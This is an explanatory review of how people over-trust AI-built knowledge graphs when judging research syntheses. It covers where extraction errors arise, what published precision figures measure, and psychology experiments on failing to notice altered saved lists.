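# Cognitive offloading and over-trust in AI-built knowledge graphs: how to review AI-assisted research synthesis

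## Background: external representations, offloading and knowledge graphs

A research synthesis, such as a systematic review, combines the findings of many studies. Some authors now prepare syntheses with AI systems that extract findings from papers and store them as a knowledge graph, a large set of short statements that each link one thing to another. Anyone who has to judge the result, whether as co-author, editor, referee or user, acts as its reviewer. The reviewer receives a written text and the graph it is based on, which perhaps nobody has read in full.

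The reviewer must decide whether to rely on the synthesis. A reviewer who reads the text and the graph together can judge whether the conclusion follows from the statements in the graph, but needs the papers to check whether those statements match them. Few reviewers have time to reread all the papers, so in practice they decide which statements to compare with their sources, and when to stop and accept the rest.

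Psychologists have found that people who store information in a list or file often fail to notice when its content is wrong. It is less clear whether the same happens to reviewers who use an AI-built graph. The answer depends on several distinctions that people tend to blur when they talk about "trusting AI".

### External representations and cognitive offloading

An external representation is information set out in the world, such as a list, table or diagram, that a person uses while thinking. Zhang and Wang (2009), in *An Exploration of the Relations between External Representations and Working Memory*, give the example of multiplying 3735 by 9278. Most adults can do this with pencil and paper, because the paper holds the intermediate results, but it is very hard to do in the head. An external representation used in place of memory, such as a saved file or a calendar entry, serves as an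 external store.

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines cognitive offloading as using physical action to reduce what a task requires of the mind. This includes storing information externally, as when someone sets a phone reminder for an appointment, but also actions that store nothing, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture.

Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, review experiments in which people drag numbered circles off a screen in order and must remember to treat a few of them differently. Participants typically get 50–60% of those special circles right from memory and 90–100% with reminders. External representations also have benefits beyond memory. Kirsh (2010), in *Thinking with external representations*, points out that a drawing stays still while a person thinks about it, that two people can point to the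 same part of it, and that it can hold a structure too complex for anyone to picture. A knowledge graph has all of these advantages. For example, an author and a referee who disagree about a review can point to the exact statement in dispute.

Offloading also has costs. Richmond and Taylor (2025), in *The Benefits and Potential Costs of Cognitive Offloading for Retrospective Information*, report that people who unexpectedly lose their notes perform worse than people who relied on memory from the start. Writing something down seems to weaken the writer's own memory of it. An external representation can hinder people even while they can see it. Zhang and Wang had students compare two columns of digits, sometimes with one column on the screen and the other in memory. They found that the visible column hindered students who had memorised the digits in an order that did not suit the comparison.

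None of this shows a general decline in thinking. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) warns against that reading and limits the findings on external storage to the tasks studied. It also notes that how often people use AI reveals little, since one person may hand over the polishing of sentences and another the core of an argument. *Doom Researching* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that the problem arises when people hand over work they needed to do themselves in order to learn, judge or synthesise. By that standard, a reviewer who lets software collect sample sizes from 100 papers gives up little, but one who lets it decide whether the papers agree hands over part of the synthesis.

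### Using an aid and endorsing its content

Arango-Muñoz (2013), in *Scaffolded Memory and Metacognitive Feelings*, distinguishes two decisions that are easy to confuse, the selection problem and the endorsement problem. Selection is choosing between working something out in the head and turning to an outside resource. Endorsement is deciding whether to accept the resulting answer as correct. It arises with ordinary memory too, as when "Sydney is the capital of Australia" comes to mind and the person rejects it. Arango-Muñoz argues that feelings of confidence or doubt guide both decisions.

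Researchers can measure how well people choose between using their own memory and using reminders. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, participants choose between earning 10 points for each item they recall unaided and fewer points for each item they recall with reminders. Someone who is right 55% of the time unaided, and always right with reminders, can expect 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 points per item from memory, so reminders are the better choice if they earn 6 points per item but not if they earn 5. Across several studies, people chose reminders more often than would have maximized their expected points.

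Endorsement is harder to study, because the person has to be able to notice that something is wrong. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, secretly added a word to lists that participants had just typed, and participants rarely noticed. They suggest two main reasons. People remember a file's content less well when they expect to have the file later, so they have little to compare it with. They also know this, so failing to recognise an item does not alarm them.

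A person can therefore choose an aid sensibly and still accept its content without good reason. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this further step "belief offloading", which means using an outside resource to form, keep or revise a belief. A reviewer who uses a graph to keep track of findings has offloaded memory, while one who comes to believe that a treatment works because the graph contains that claim has offloaded a belief.

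Most reviewers do not make the selection themselves, because the authors have already chosen to build the graph and submitted it with the manuscript. Reviewers still have to decide whether to endorse each statement that matters to the conclusion.

### Nodes, edges and provenance links

Specialists still disagree about how to define a knowledge graph. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define it broadly as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, in which nodes represent things and edges represent relations between them. In their simplest example, "Santiago is the capital of Chile", Santiago and Chile are nodes, and "is the capital of" labels the edge from the first to the second. An edge together with its two nodes is called a triple, which is the unit that a reviewer checks.

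An invented example from health research looks like this:

evening walking → shortens → time taken to fall asleep

Suppose the edge came from this sentence in a paper: "Among adults over 65 with insomnia, evening walks shortened the time taken to fall asleep by nine minutes." A provenance link connects the edge to that sentence. A reviewer who follows it finds that the edge has the right relation and direction but omits the age group, the insomnia and the size of the effect. Hogan and colleagues use "context" to mean the setting in which a statement holds. A graph can store context only if someone designs it to. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) cautions that language models may oversimplify conditional relations in particular.

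Provenance links exist in working systems. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph of climate research in which every edge taken from a paper carries a supporting passage. In one example, an edge stating that the climate model CESM2 has the component CAM6 comes with a sentence describing CAM6 as the model's atmospheric part. *EGT-KG* (2026) describes a smaller graph from 30 papers, mostly in materials science, in which each edge keeps a short passage that a user can trace to its document and position. Such links lower the access cost, the time and effort needed to look at the original source, but they don't show that anyone has looked at it.

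### A graph of 2,000 edges

Suppose an AI system has extracted 2,000 edges from 100 papers on exercise and sleep. Researchers writing a review have used the graph to conclude that evening walking helps older adults fall asleep sooner. The reviewer has the manuscript, the graph and access to all 100 papers.

A graph of 2,000 edges from 100 papers is a realistic size for a system's output before filtering. Acharya and colleagues' system extracted 39,964 candidate edges from 2,000 papers, or about 20 per paper, and automated checks reduced these to 23,327, or about 12 per paper. Some systems also already use knowledge graphs to produce written syntheses. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a "deep research" system, which searches for sources and writes a report from them. The system builds a knowledge graph as it goes and uses it to choose its next searches.

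If comparing one edge with its passage takes two minutes, comparing all 2,000 takes about 67 hours, and hardly any referee will do that. But some edges matter more than others to the conclusion about walking. It might depend on only 40 of them, which would take 80 minutes to compare.

Following the provenance links for those 40 edges lets a reviewer estimate the graph's precision, which is the share of its edges that are correct. Even a perfect check would not measure recall, which is the share of the relevant findings in the papers that the graph contains. If three of the 100 papers reported that walking made no difference and the system extracted nothing from them, the reviewer could follow every link in the graph without discovering the omission.

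### Trust, reliance and over-trust

Trust is a person's belief that a source is correct, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the output, such as accepting an edge, editing it, or opening the paper to check. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and note that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A referee with a deadline the next morning may have to do this. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that the wish to save time or reduce workload also shapes reliance, so reliance can change when trust does not. A survey in which referees say they are sceptical of AI-built graphs is therefore weak evidence of how many provenance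 links they open.

Checking less is not an error in itself. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the argument that losing speed at mental arithmetic is a minor worry, because calculators are highly reliable and the stakes of a mistake are typically low. The same reasoning applies to edges, and a rough rule captures it. Let p be the probability that an edge is wrong, L the loss if a wrong edge gets through, and c the cost of checking it. Assuming that a check always finds the error, checking pays when

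p × L > c.

In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, the system's developers judged 2.4% of its extracted edges to be faulty in some way. At that rate, the sleep graph would contain about 48 faulty edges. If an error in a background edge would take ten minutes to correct later, the expected loss is 0.024 × 10, or about a quarter of a minute, so a two-minute check isn't worth the time. If an error in another edge would force 50 hours of reanalysis, the expected loss is 72 minutes, so the check is well worth the time. In practice, a reviewer seldom knows a graph's error rate and has to check some edges to estimate it.

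Over-trust means accepting output with less checking than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The term describes behaviour, so a reviewer can over-trust a graph while professing doubts about it. It differs slightly from "over-reliance", which Raees and Papangelis use for accepting incorrect advice; they call rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". A reviewer who accepts the 40 crucial edges unread, all of which happen to be right, has over-trusted the graph without accepting anything false. Another reviewer who checks every crucial edge carefully, but misreads one difficult passage and accepts an error, has over-relied on the graph in their sense without over-trusting it. Experiments mostly count the wrong answers people accept, so they provide evidence about over-trust only when they also record how much people checked.

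### From people's own stores to AI-made graphs

People have been found to check information less when they keep it in their own external stores, and they may also check less when an AI system has built the knowledge graph. In both cases, the information is stored externally, the person remembers little to test it against, and going back to the source takes effort.

The problem could be worse for the reviewer of the sleep graph than for Risko and colleagues' participants. The participants had heard and typed the words less than a minute or so before, whereas the reviewer may never have read most of the 100 papers and so would have no memory for a false edge to contradict. Other differences could help the reviewer. People have good reason to regard a file they have just typed as their own work, but a reviewer has no such reason to trust a machine-built graph, and some may be more suspicious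 of it from the start. Reviewers can also check the graph against the papers, while the participants had only heard the words and had no source to consult.

Professional experience might also matter, but the evidence is thin. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, while referees and editors usually know their field. A finding about people's own lists is a reason to expect something similar with AI-built graphs, but only studies of people working with AI-made structures can show that it happens.

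## How an AI system builds a knowledge graph from papers, and where errors enter

Most systems that turn papers into knowledge graphs choose papers, split the text, extract statements, merge names that mean the same thing, fit the relations to a fixed list and attach a passage to each edge. Some also summarise parts of the graph. Errors can enter at every step. A reviewer can spot a few of them by reading the graph, but can find most only by opening the papers, and some only by looking for papers that the system never read.

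### Choosing papers and splitting the text

Acharya and colleagues started from a small set of core climate papers, followed citations two levels out, and had a language model decide from titles and abstracts which papers were relevant. *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph of lifestyle and chronic disease. The team searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and kept 170,268 of 373,566 records. Their system read only the abstracts, so the graph leaves out any finding that appears only in the full text, and nothing in the graph shows a reviewer that an edge is missing.

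Many systems then cut the text into chunks. Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, use chunks of 1,500 to 2,000 characters and repeat 150 characters from each chunk in the next. The system in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* processes three sentences at a time, with the previous three as context. If a chunk ends between a finding and the sentence that qualifies it, the model may extract the finding without the qualification.

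Splitting can also separate a pronoun from what it refers to. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing extracted edges, mentions unresolved pronouns as a fault in such output. A reviewer can spot an edge that begins with "this association" without opening the paper. If the model has replaced the pronoun with the wrong noun, the error is harder to spot because the edge reads normally.

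### Extracting statements

A language model next lists the things each chunk mentions and the relations between them. It may add a relation that the text does not contain, get one wrong, or leave one out.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* describes a system whose developers examined all 6,014 edges that it had extracted from web pages at one stage of its work on 100 research tasks. They classed 2.4% of the edges as faulty. Most of these (1.48% of all edges) were "loosely relevant", meaning that the evidence was related to the edge but did not state it directly. Another 0.65% were hallucinations with no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted the direction or meaning of a relation. In one distorted edge, misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media "exacerbates" legal barriers for transgender people. In fact, the misrepresentation resulted from the barriers, and the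 system later corrected the edge. Both versions sound plausible, so someone reading only the graph would have little reason to question the wrong one.

Omissions are harder to count, but comparing models gives some idea of their scale. Xie, Fang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, gave four language models the same instructions and the same 9,978 abstracts about a type of cancer immunotherapy. The models extracted between 20,122 and 45,957 edges. Any two models shared only 6–11% of the distinct edges in their combined graphs. Some of the difference may come from wording that the researchers' clean-up did not reconcile. But experts judged most edges in a sample correct, so the models seem to have differed mainly in which true statements they extracted. A finding's absence from the sleep graph is therefore weak evidence that it is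 absent from the papers.

To limit omissions, Kang and colleagues' system flags any output with fewer than three edges and asks the model to try again. Retrying could recover a missed finding, but when an abstract reports only one finding, it could also push the model to add edges the abstract doesn't support. A later check for support in the abstract should catch some of these edges.

### Merging names and fitting a schema

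One paper may use "sleep latency" and another "time taken to fall asleep" for the same measure. If the system doesn't merge the two terms, a reviewer who looks up one finds only some of the evidence. If it merges terms that mean different things, the graph still looks correct, so the reviewer has to notice that the source passage uses a different term and check whether it means the same thing.

Acharya and colleagues' system gives most pairs of names a similarity score. It automatically merges pairs that score 0.80 or above and uses a language model to check those between 0.55 and 0.80. In a test of these limits, the language model rejected 43 of 636 matches (about 7%) that scored between 0.80 and 0.85, a range in which the system merges names automatically. The system is stricter with the names of climate models, because ACCESS-ESM1 and ACCESS-ESM1.5 look almost identical but are different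 models.

Even a routine merge of two names can change what a claim means. *ClimateViz* (2025), which builds small graphs from climate charts, gives replacing "Greenland" with "Greenland Ice Sheet" as an example of standardising names. That suits a chart about melting ice but not one about air temperature in Greenland's towns. Errors in identifiers are even harder to see, because few reviewers would recognise the codes. *BioMedGraphica* reports that a language model matched a genetic sequence in one database to the wrong entry in another.

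Merging also combines repeated statements. In the climate graph, papers that make the same statement share one edge, which lists the papers and keeps a passage from each. About 11% of the distinct edges from the literature list two or more papers. But the system does not distinguish a paper that reports a finding from later papers that only cite it, so an edge that lists five papers may rest on a single experiment.

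Many systems then compare each edge with a schema, a list of the permitted types of node and relation. This can catch some reversed edges. For example, a language model might misread a sentence that begins with the atmospheric component CAM6 and extract an edge saying that CAM6 has the climate model CESM2 as a component. The schema allows a climate model to have a component but not the reverse, so the software discards the edge. A schema can't catch a reversed edge between two nodes of the same type. If it allows one disease to cause another, it accepts both "insomnia causes depression" and "depression causes insomnia".

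Schemas also remove true statements. The climate schema led the system to discard 11,050 edges, and a model judge considered 93.4% of them correct. One linked a particular climate model to a wind variable it produces, but the schema allows only a component of a model to produce a variable. A reviewer looking at the graph can't tell an edge discarded for this reason from a finding that no paper reported. A schema that fits the papers poorly can also change a claim. If it has a relation for "lowers" but none for "is associated with", the language model has to omit a correlation or record it as causal.

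### Attaching passages and summarising the graph

The system also needs a passage to support each edge. A language model can invent or reword a quotation, so Acharya and colleagues use software to search for each passage in the paper's text. At their strictest setting, 7.7% of passages had no close enough match. The share fell to 1.4% when they left out passages that interpreted tables or figures, so most failures came from the way software converts tables and figures into text. Papers often report their main numbers in tables, so a system that discards unmatched passages may lose those results.

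A system can find a passage for an edge even if the passage doesn't support it. Bykampadi and colleagues compared several ways of building a graph from the same 100 documents. Adding passages and a basic check for support hardly changed the graph, which went from 2,881 to 2,912 edges. The share of edges that matched a list made by human annotators went from 6.6% to 6.7%. That share rose to 12.9% when language models with assigned subject areas approved, rejected or revised each edge, which left 1,077 edges. A reviewer who sees a passage beside every edge could easily assume that the system had reviewed the edges in this way.

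Such checks can also be too strict. In the climate system, a language model decides whether the passage supports the edge, which raised the estimated share of correct edges from 94.7% to 99.0%. But human annotators considered 79% of the rejected edges in their sample valid, and a reviewer will never see such findings in the graph. In one case, the passage described an upgrade to a land component without naming the climate model it belonged to.

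Some systems also summarise the graph. GraphRAG, a Microsoft system, divides a graph into groups of closely connected nodes and summarises each group in advance, then uses the summaries to answer questions about the whole collection. The likely error is a summary that claims more than the edges support. To a reviewer, it would look like an ordinary sentence, and checking it would require finding the edges it was based on and then the passages those edges came from.

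The nearest available measurement concerns single terms. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* tested seven models on finding broader concepts for specific ones, such as "infant media exposure" for "infant television viewing at 12 months of age". The models averaged between 3.1 and 3.8 on a 0-to-5 accuracy scale, compared with 4.0 to 4.8 for the original extraction. Another language model did the scoring and tended to mark models down for leaving a term unchanged, so wrong generalisations account for only part of the gap.

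### How a finding loses its conditions

The invented sentence about evening walks shows how several small changes add up. Suppose the paper reports the nine-minute effect in adults over 65 with insomnia and, a paragraph later, adds, "We saw no such change in participants who slept well."

The system puts the two sentences in different chunks. From the first, the language model extracts the edge shown earlier, from evening walking to the time taken to fall asleep, without the age group, the insomnia or the size of the effect. It extracts nothing from the second, because the schema has no relation for the absence of an effect. The system then merges "evening walking" with "walking", replaces "time taken to fall asleep" with the technical term, and fits "shortens" to the nearest relation in the schema:

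walking → lowers → sleep onset latency

The edge now omits the time of day as well. Its provenance link still works, and the passage supports the relation and its direction, so a reviewer who checks only those would mark the edge correct. If another paper reports that walking helped students with jet lag, the system may attach that paper to the same edge, which would then seem to have more support.

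An edge without conditions appears to apply to everyone. The sleep review can therefore cite it as evidence that evening walking helps older adults fall asleep sooner, although the paper found this only in those with insomnia. A reviewer who follows the link to the passage can see that the participants had insomnia. The sentence about people who slept well is outside the passage, so the reviewer has to open the paper to find it.

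In medicine, an edge that has lost a condition can be dangerous. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a common first treatment for high blood pressure. It is unsuitable for patients with narrowed arteries to both kidneys, for whom amlodipine is a better choice. A graph may contain "lisinopril treats hypertension" and "amlodipine treats hypertension" without showing which drug to prefer for whom. Adding a separate edge for the kidney problem still leaves the user to work out how the three edges fit together. Parekh and colleagues instead attach a list of conditions, such as pregnancy or kidney disease, to the edge.

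Other designs store the conditions elsewhere. Acharya and colleagues make experiments and regions into nodes, so a conditional statement becomes a path through several edges. They also store whole paragraphs as evidence, which keeps nearby qualifications visible. In *DeepEvidence* (2026), a biomedical research system, the language model is instructed to keep the species, cell type and laboratory test in a written note, so someone who reads only the nodes and edges would miss them. Kang and colleagues' schema has a node type for populations, but separate edges from walking to a lower risk and from walking to older adults do not show that the lower risk was found only in older adults.

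A field for conditions in a knowledge graph helps only if the system fills it in. *MatPROV* (Tsuruta and Kumagai, 2025) used language models to extract procedures for making materials, and scored conditions such as temperature and duration separately from the steps. The best setup recovered about 80% of the conditions for the parts of a procedure that it had extracted correctly. The test used only 25 papers and one expert, but it suggests that a system can get a statement right and still miss about a fifth of its conditions.

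### How an edge hides doubt

Authors express much of their doubt through small words such as "may", which can be lost when a claim becomes a triple. "Evening walks may shorten the time taken to fall asleep" and "evening walks shorten the time taken to fall asleep" can both produce the same edge, because a triple holds only two things and the relation between them. It also has no place for a remark that the trial was small or that the result just missed statistical significance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists negation, uncertainty and experimental context among the features of scientific claims that often do not fit into simple triples.

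Standardising relations can remove more detail. *ClimateViz* turns "was about" into "amount", which can drop the word that marks a figure as approximate. It also turns "led to" into "contributes to", which weakens a causal claim. Because the graph can understate a paper's claims as well as overstate them, a reviewer cannot correct for these errors by discounting every edge equally.

Some graphs do record doubt. *DeepEvidence* has relations for evidence that refutes a claim or is inconclusive. Kang and colleagues give each edge a confidence score that reflects the study's design and the amount of supporting evidence. The score can distinguish a randomised trial from a weaker kind of study, but it doesn't show whether the trial's researchers doubted their own result. Someone reading the graph has to open the passage to find that doubt, even when the paper states it in the same sentence as the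 claim.

### What published precision figures measure

Published accuracy figures for AI-built graphs range from nearly perfect to very poor, partly because researchers measure different things. The table shows the share of edges judged correct in five evaluations. Bykampadi and colleagues sampled edges that appeared in only one of two graphs, one built with the subject-area review by language models and the other without any review.

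| Source | Edges judged | Judge | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Tale of Two Graphs* | 6,014 from web pages | Not identified | Stated in the evidence, with the right direction and meaning | 97.6% |
| Acharya and colleagues | 631 from climate papers, after filtering | Majority of three people | Passage supports the edge | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 151 from immunotherapy abstracts | Two experts | Meets a written standard, applied strictly | 91.4% |
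| Kang and colleagues | Edges from 200 lifestyle abstracts | Comparison with expert annotations | Matches an annotation | About 88% |
| Bykampadi and colleagues | 40 found only in the reviewed graph | Two people, with a third for disagreements | Passage supports the edge at least partly | 85.0% |
| Bykampadi and colleagues | 40 found only in the unreviewed graph | Same | Same | 62.5% |

A graph's score can depend more on how "correct" is defined than on the graph's quality. Bykampadi and colleagues' reviewed graph scored 12.9% when an edge had to match the annotators' list exactly. Yet people who checked a sample of the graph's edges found at least partial support for most of them. The list did not include every true statement in the documents, so many true edges counted as errors. *ArticleMiner* (2026) warns against comparing scores that require every field to match with scores that give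 credit for partial overlap.

Comparing a graph with a reference database causes a similar problem. *AI-powered Immune Cell Knowledge Graph (ICKG) with granular immune contexts* reports precision of 77–88% by this method, but a true finding not yet in the database would count as wrong. Other definitions of success inflate the score. *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction* reports an accuracy of 97.6% for genes, but one correct extraction from any of several papers counted as success, so accuracy on a single paper may be lower.

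Human and model judges can also disagree about whether an edge is correct. Xie and colleagues' experts accepted 48 of 51 edges, while a language model accepted only 30 of them. In the climate study, the model judge's estimate was almost the same as the human one, but the model was allowed to use its own knowledge to fill in names missing from the passage. The same model had also done the final filtering, so the human check of 631 edges is better evidence. In *GRID* (2026), which builds graphs from security texts, people and a model judge agreed on 154 of 191 decisions (81%) about whether an edge was correct.

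Human judges need a clear standard too. Xie and colleagues' two experts at first agreed on only 55% of the edges. They agreed on 92% after rescoring the same edges with written rules, and then on 94 of 100 new ones. An expert's verdict on an edge therefore means little unless the reader knows what rule the expert applied.

Accuracy also varies with the subject, the schema and the type of document. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), experts reviewed 429 links a language model had proposed between terms in scientific vocabularies. They accepted about 85% of the links within a field but only 75% of those between fields. When Acharya and colleagues ran their climate system on 25 papers with another team's schema, its score fell to 93%. *From Static Bibliometrics to Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) adds that extraction quality often differs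 between scientific papers, patents and policy documents.

A graph of exercise and sleep is probably more like Kang and colleagues' lifestyle graph than one that records the components of climate models. At 88% precision, 240 of its 2,000 edges would be wrong, compared with 20 at 99%. Newer language models outperform the ones in these evaluations, so a current system may do better, but a reviewer would have to check a sample of its edges to find out.

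A plain triple has nowhere to record the conditions on a finding, so better extraction would not stop them from being lost. The figures in the table don't measure how many edges have lost a condition. None of the three error types in *A Tale of Two Graphs* is a missing condition. Bykampadi and colleagues' annotators could mark an edge as partly supported if the evidence was incomplete or slightly underspecified, but the published figure combines those edges with the fully supported ones. Someone who checks only whether the passage supports "walking lowers sleep onset latency" can reasonably answer yes, even though the finding applies only to older adults with insomnia. The edge then counts as correct in the precision score.

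## What people stop checking when information is stored outside the head

The edge "walking lowers sleep onset latency" looks like any other in the sleep graph, so a reviewer can't tell that it omits the conditions under which the finding held. Psychologists have studied a simpler case, in which people open a list they typed themselves and it contains a word they didn't type. The experiments help explain why people accept a wrong entry and what helps them catch it.

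### A word added in secret

In the first of three experiments by Risko and colleagues, 72 psychology students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each word into a text file. The researchers then switched off the screen and had the students count backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the screen came back on, the students wrote down the words they had heard, with the file open in front of them. They also rated, from 0% to 100%, how confident they were that each word had been on the original list. For the first three lists, the file was unchanged. While the students were counting after the fourth list, a researcher typed an extra word into the file, at the top for half the students and in the middle for the other half.

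All 72 students wrote down the extra word, but they lost nothing by doing so, and 19 of them gave it a confidence of 0%. The confidence ratings are therefore a better guide to what they believed. Mean confidence in the extra word was 79% when it was in the middle of the list and 46% when it came first, compared with 89% for the genuine words on the final list. Students gave even genuine words in the first position only 70%, so part of their doubt about the extra word there was unrelated to its having been added.

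The researchers then asked increasingly pointed questions. When they asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, 86% of the students with a mid-list insertion showed no knowledge of the added word. Finally, the researchers said they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. Only 28% of the mid-list group and 53% of the other group chose correctly, compared with about 5% expected from guessing. Despite the warning, the rest picked a word they had really heard.

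In a second experiment, the researchers had 40 students use the altered file, then took it away and asked which words had been on the final list. The students said yes to the extra word 60% of the time, nearly as often as to genuine words (66%) and far more often than to new words (2.5%). They had just read the extra word and copied it out, so it understandably seemed familiar, but they misremembered where they had seen it. They made the same mistake with 40% of the words from the previous list, and after correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers could not reliably distinguish that figure from the 60%.

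Students might copy a word without believing it was on the original list, so the third experiment had 120 students judge whether each word had been there. They saw the words one at a time, with the file available. About 78% accepted the extra word, and most of those answered "definitely". In a later test without the file, they accepted only about 4% of new words. The comparison suggests that finding a word in their own file did much to persuade them, but it exaggerates the effect, because "yes" had been the right answer to every earlier question in the test with the file and some students may have been answering out of habit. The position of the extra word made no clear difference this time, so the contrast between 79% and 46% in the first experiment may not be reliable.

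Some students seem to have sensed that something was wrong but accepted the inserted word anyway. Students who accepted a mid-list insertion took about 1.6 seconds to judge it, while those who accepted a genuine word in the same position took about 1.1 seconds.

It was reasonable for the students to rely on their files. In the first experiment, each student's four files contained 76 genuine words and one false one, so someone who accepted everything would have been right about 99% of the time. Saved information usually helps. *Take a load off* (Richmond, Kearley and colleagues, 2023) used invented drug interactions such as "Norvasc + Antivert = bloating", which have a similar form to the edges of a graph. Participants did better when they could save part of each interaction than when they relied on memory alone, and better still when they could save all of it.

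The experiments show how rarely people notice a wrong entry when they can check the store only against their own memory. This isn't over-trust, because the students also had little at stake and no recording to replay.

### What a warning changes

Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility*, tested whether people notice more once they know that someone can alter their file. Their first experiment had 32 participants and five lists. As before, the researchers secretly added a word to the fourth list. They then told participants which word they had added and asked whether they had noticed it. Only 19% said yes. The researchers then added a word to the fifth list.

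Before the warning, 94% of participants accepted the extra word, and afterwards 72% did. For comparison, every participant accepted the genuine word just before it in the list, both before and after the warning.

After the warning, people were better at telling false words from genuine ones. They rejected more false words but no more of the words they had really seen. If they had simply come to distrust the file, they would have rejected more of both. A simple measure of this ability is the share of people who accept the genuine word minus the share who accept the false one. Accepting everything or rejecting everything gives a score of zero. In this experiment, the difference grew from 6 to 28 percentage points.

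The fall from 94% to 72% among 32 participants means that seven fewer people accepted the word, which is a small basis for a conclusion. Participants could also have said yes out of habit. The second experiment, with 160 people online, addressed both problems. Participants could see their saved list and had to type only the words they believed had been in the original. After the fourth list, half of them received the warning.

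| Group | Accepted the extra word (fourth → fifth list) | Accepted the genuine word | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, warned | 94% → 72% | 100% → 100% | 6 → 28 |
| Experiment 2, warned | 78% → 41% | 93% → 90% | 15 → 49 |
| Experiment 2, not warned | 65% → 58% | 94% → 88% | 29 → 30 |

The unwarned group accepted slightly fewer words of both kinds on the fifth list, so the gap between them hardly changed, as you would expect from a small rise in general scepticism. The warned group's gap more than tripled. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, because they already differed by 14 points before the warning, even though the researchers had treated both groups identically until then. But the warning clearly helped people reject the false word in particular.

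It did not help everyone. In the first experiment, 66% of participants thought that the researchers had altered the fifth list, but only 34% could pick out the added word. In the second, 78% of the warned group thought the list had been altered, and 58% could pick out the word. Many people therefore suspected that their list contained an error but could not find it.

Pereira and colleagues suggest two ways the warning could have worked. Participants may have tried harder to remember the fifth list as they typed it, or they may have relied more on memory when deciding what to accept. The second explanation has some support, because people in the larger experiment who said they had relied on memory more than on the file were less likely to accept the extra word. But they said so after the test, and some may have reached that view because they had spotted the word. Warned and unwarned participants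 also described their strategies similarly. Under either explanation, the warning could only help people who had some memory of the original list.

### Weaker memory for what is saved

Kelly and Risko (2022), in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, examined why people remember less of what they expect to have available later. They told some participants that they could use their study list in a memory test and others that they could not, but nobody had the list during the test. Participants decided how long to study. The expectation changed their study time and strategies, which partly explained why those expecting the list remembered less. Much of the difference remained after the researchers accounted for effort, so effort is probably not the only cause.

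People can remember much less of what they write down when they expect to have their notes. In *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall* (Lu, Kelly and Risko, 2020), 80 students wrote down lists of related words. The same students recalled 71% of the words when they were told in advance that they would not have the list at the test, and 48% when they had expected to have it and learned otherwise only just before the test.

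What people do remember also affects which errors they can catch. Each of those lists consisted of words related to one missing word, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake" for "sleep". When students had counted on having the list, 40% of them wrongly recalled the missing word, compared with 21% when they knew they would not have it. Two earlier experiments found larger differences, of 38% against 10% and 35% against 13%. The students seem to have remembered the theme of the list but not the details they needed to reject a word that fitted it. Lu and colleagues suggest that remembering the theme could still let people spot an entry that flagrantly clashes with it.

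Risko and colleagues make a similar point about their own lists. All the words in a list were unrelated to each other, so an added word did not stand out for being unrelated. They expect that people would notice "apple" more often if it were added to a list of words about sleep, but would still often accept "sleep".

People may forget even the theme when the material is more complicated. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, used a list of 48 words from eight categories instead of a short list with a single theme. In the first experiment, with 40 students, those who had expected to have the list later recognised 68% of its words and wrongly recognised 20% of new ones, compared with 85% and 11% for those who knew they would not have it. The students who had expected to have the list also recalled words from fewer categories.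 A second experiment, again with 40 students, produced nearly the same results. A graph with 2,000 edges from 100 papers is more like the longer list, so even someone who had read all the papers might have only a patchy sense of what belongs in it.

People can still remember information that they have saved. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments with 172 students each. In the first, students copied layouts of 12 pictures from a model that they could not see while placing the pictures. Half of them had to wait two seconds each time they reopened the model. The others looked at it more often (3.6 times per layout, compared with 2.3) and finished sooner, but in a surprise test they put fewer pictures in the right place (5.9 out of 12, compared with 7.1).

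In the third experiment, some students had to copy one picture at a time, so they hardly had to remember anything. In the later test, those who had not expected it placed 1.8 of 12 pictures correctly. Those who knew the test was coming placed 4.2, not reliably fewer than students who had been free to copy as they liked. They also took about ten seconds longer over each layout. Students who looked things up therefore remembered little unless they had a reason to learn.

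None of the altered-list experiments compared people who expected to have their file with people who did not. Weaker memory plausibly makes a false entry harder to notice, but the evidence for this is indirect.

### Belief in the store, and an excuse for not remembering

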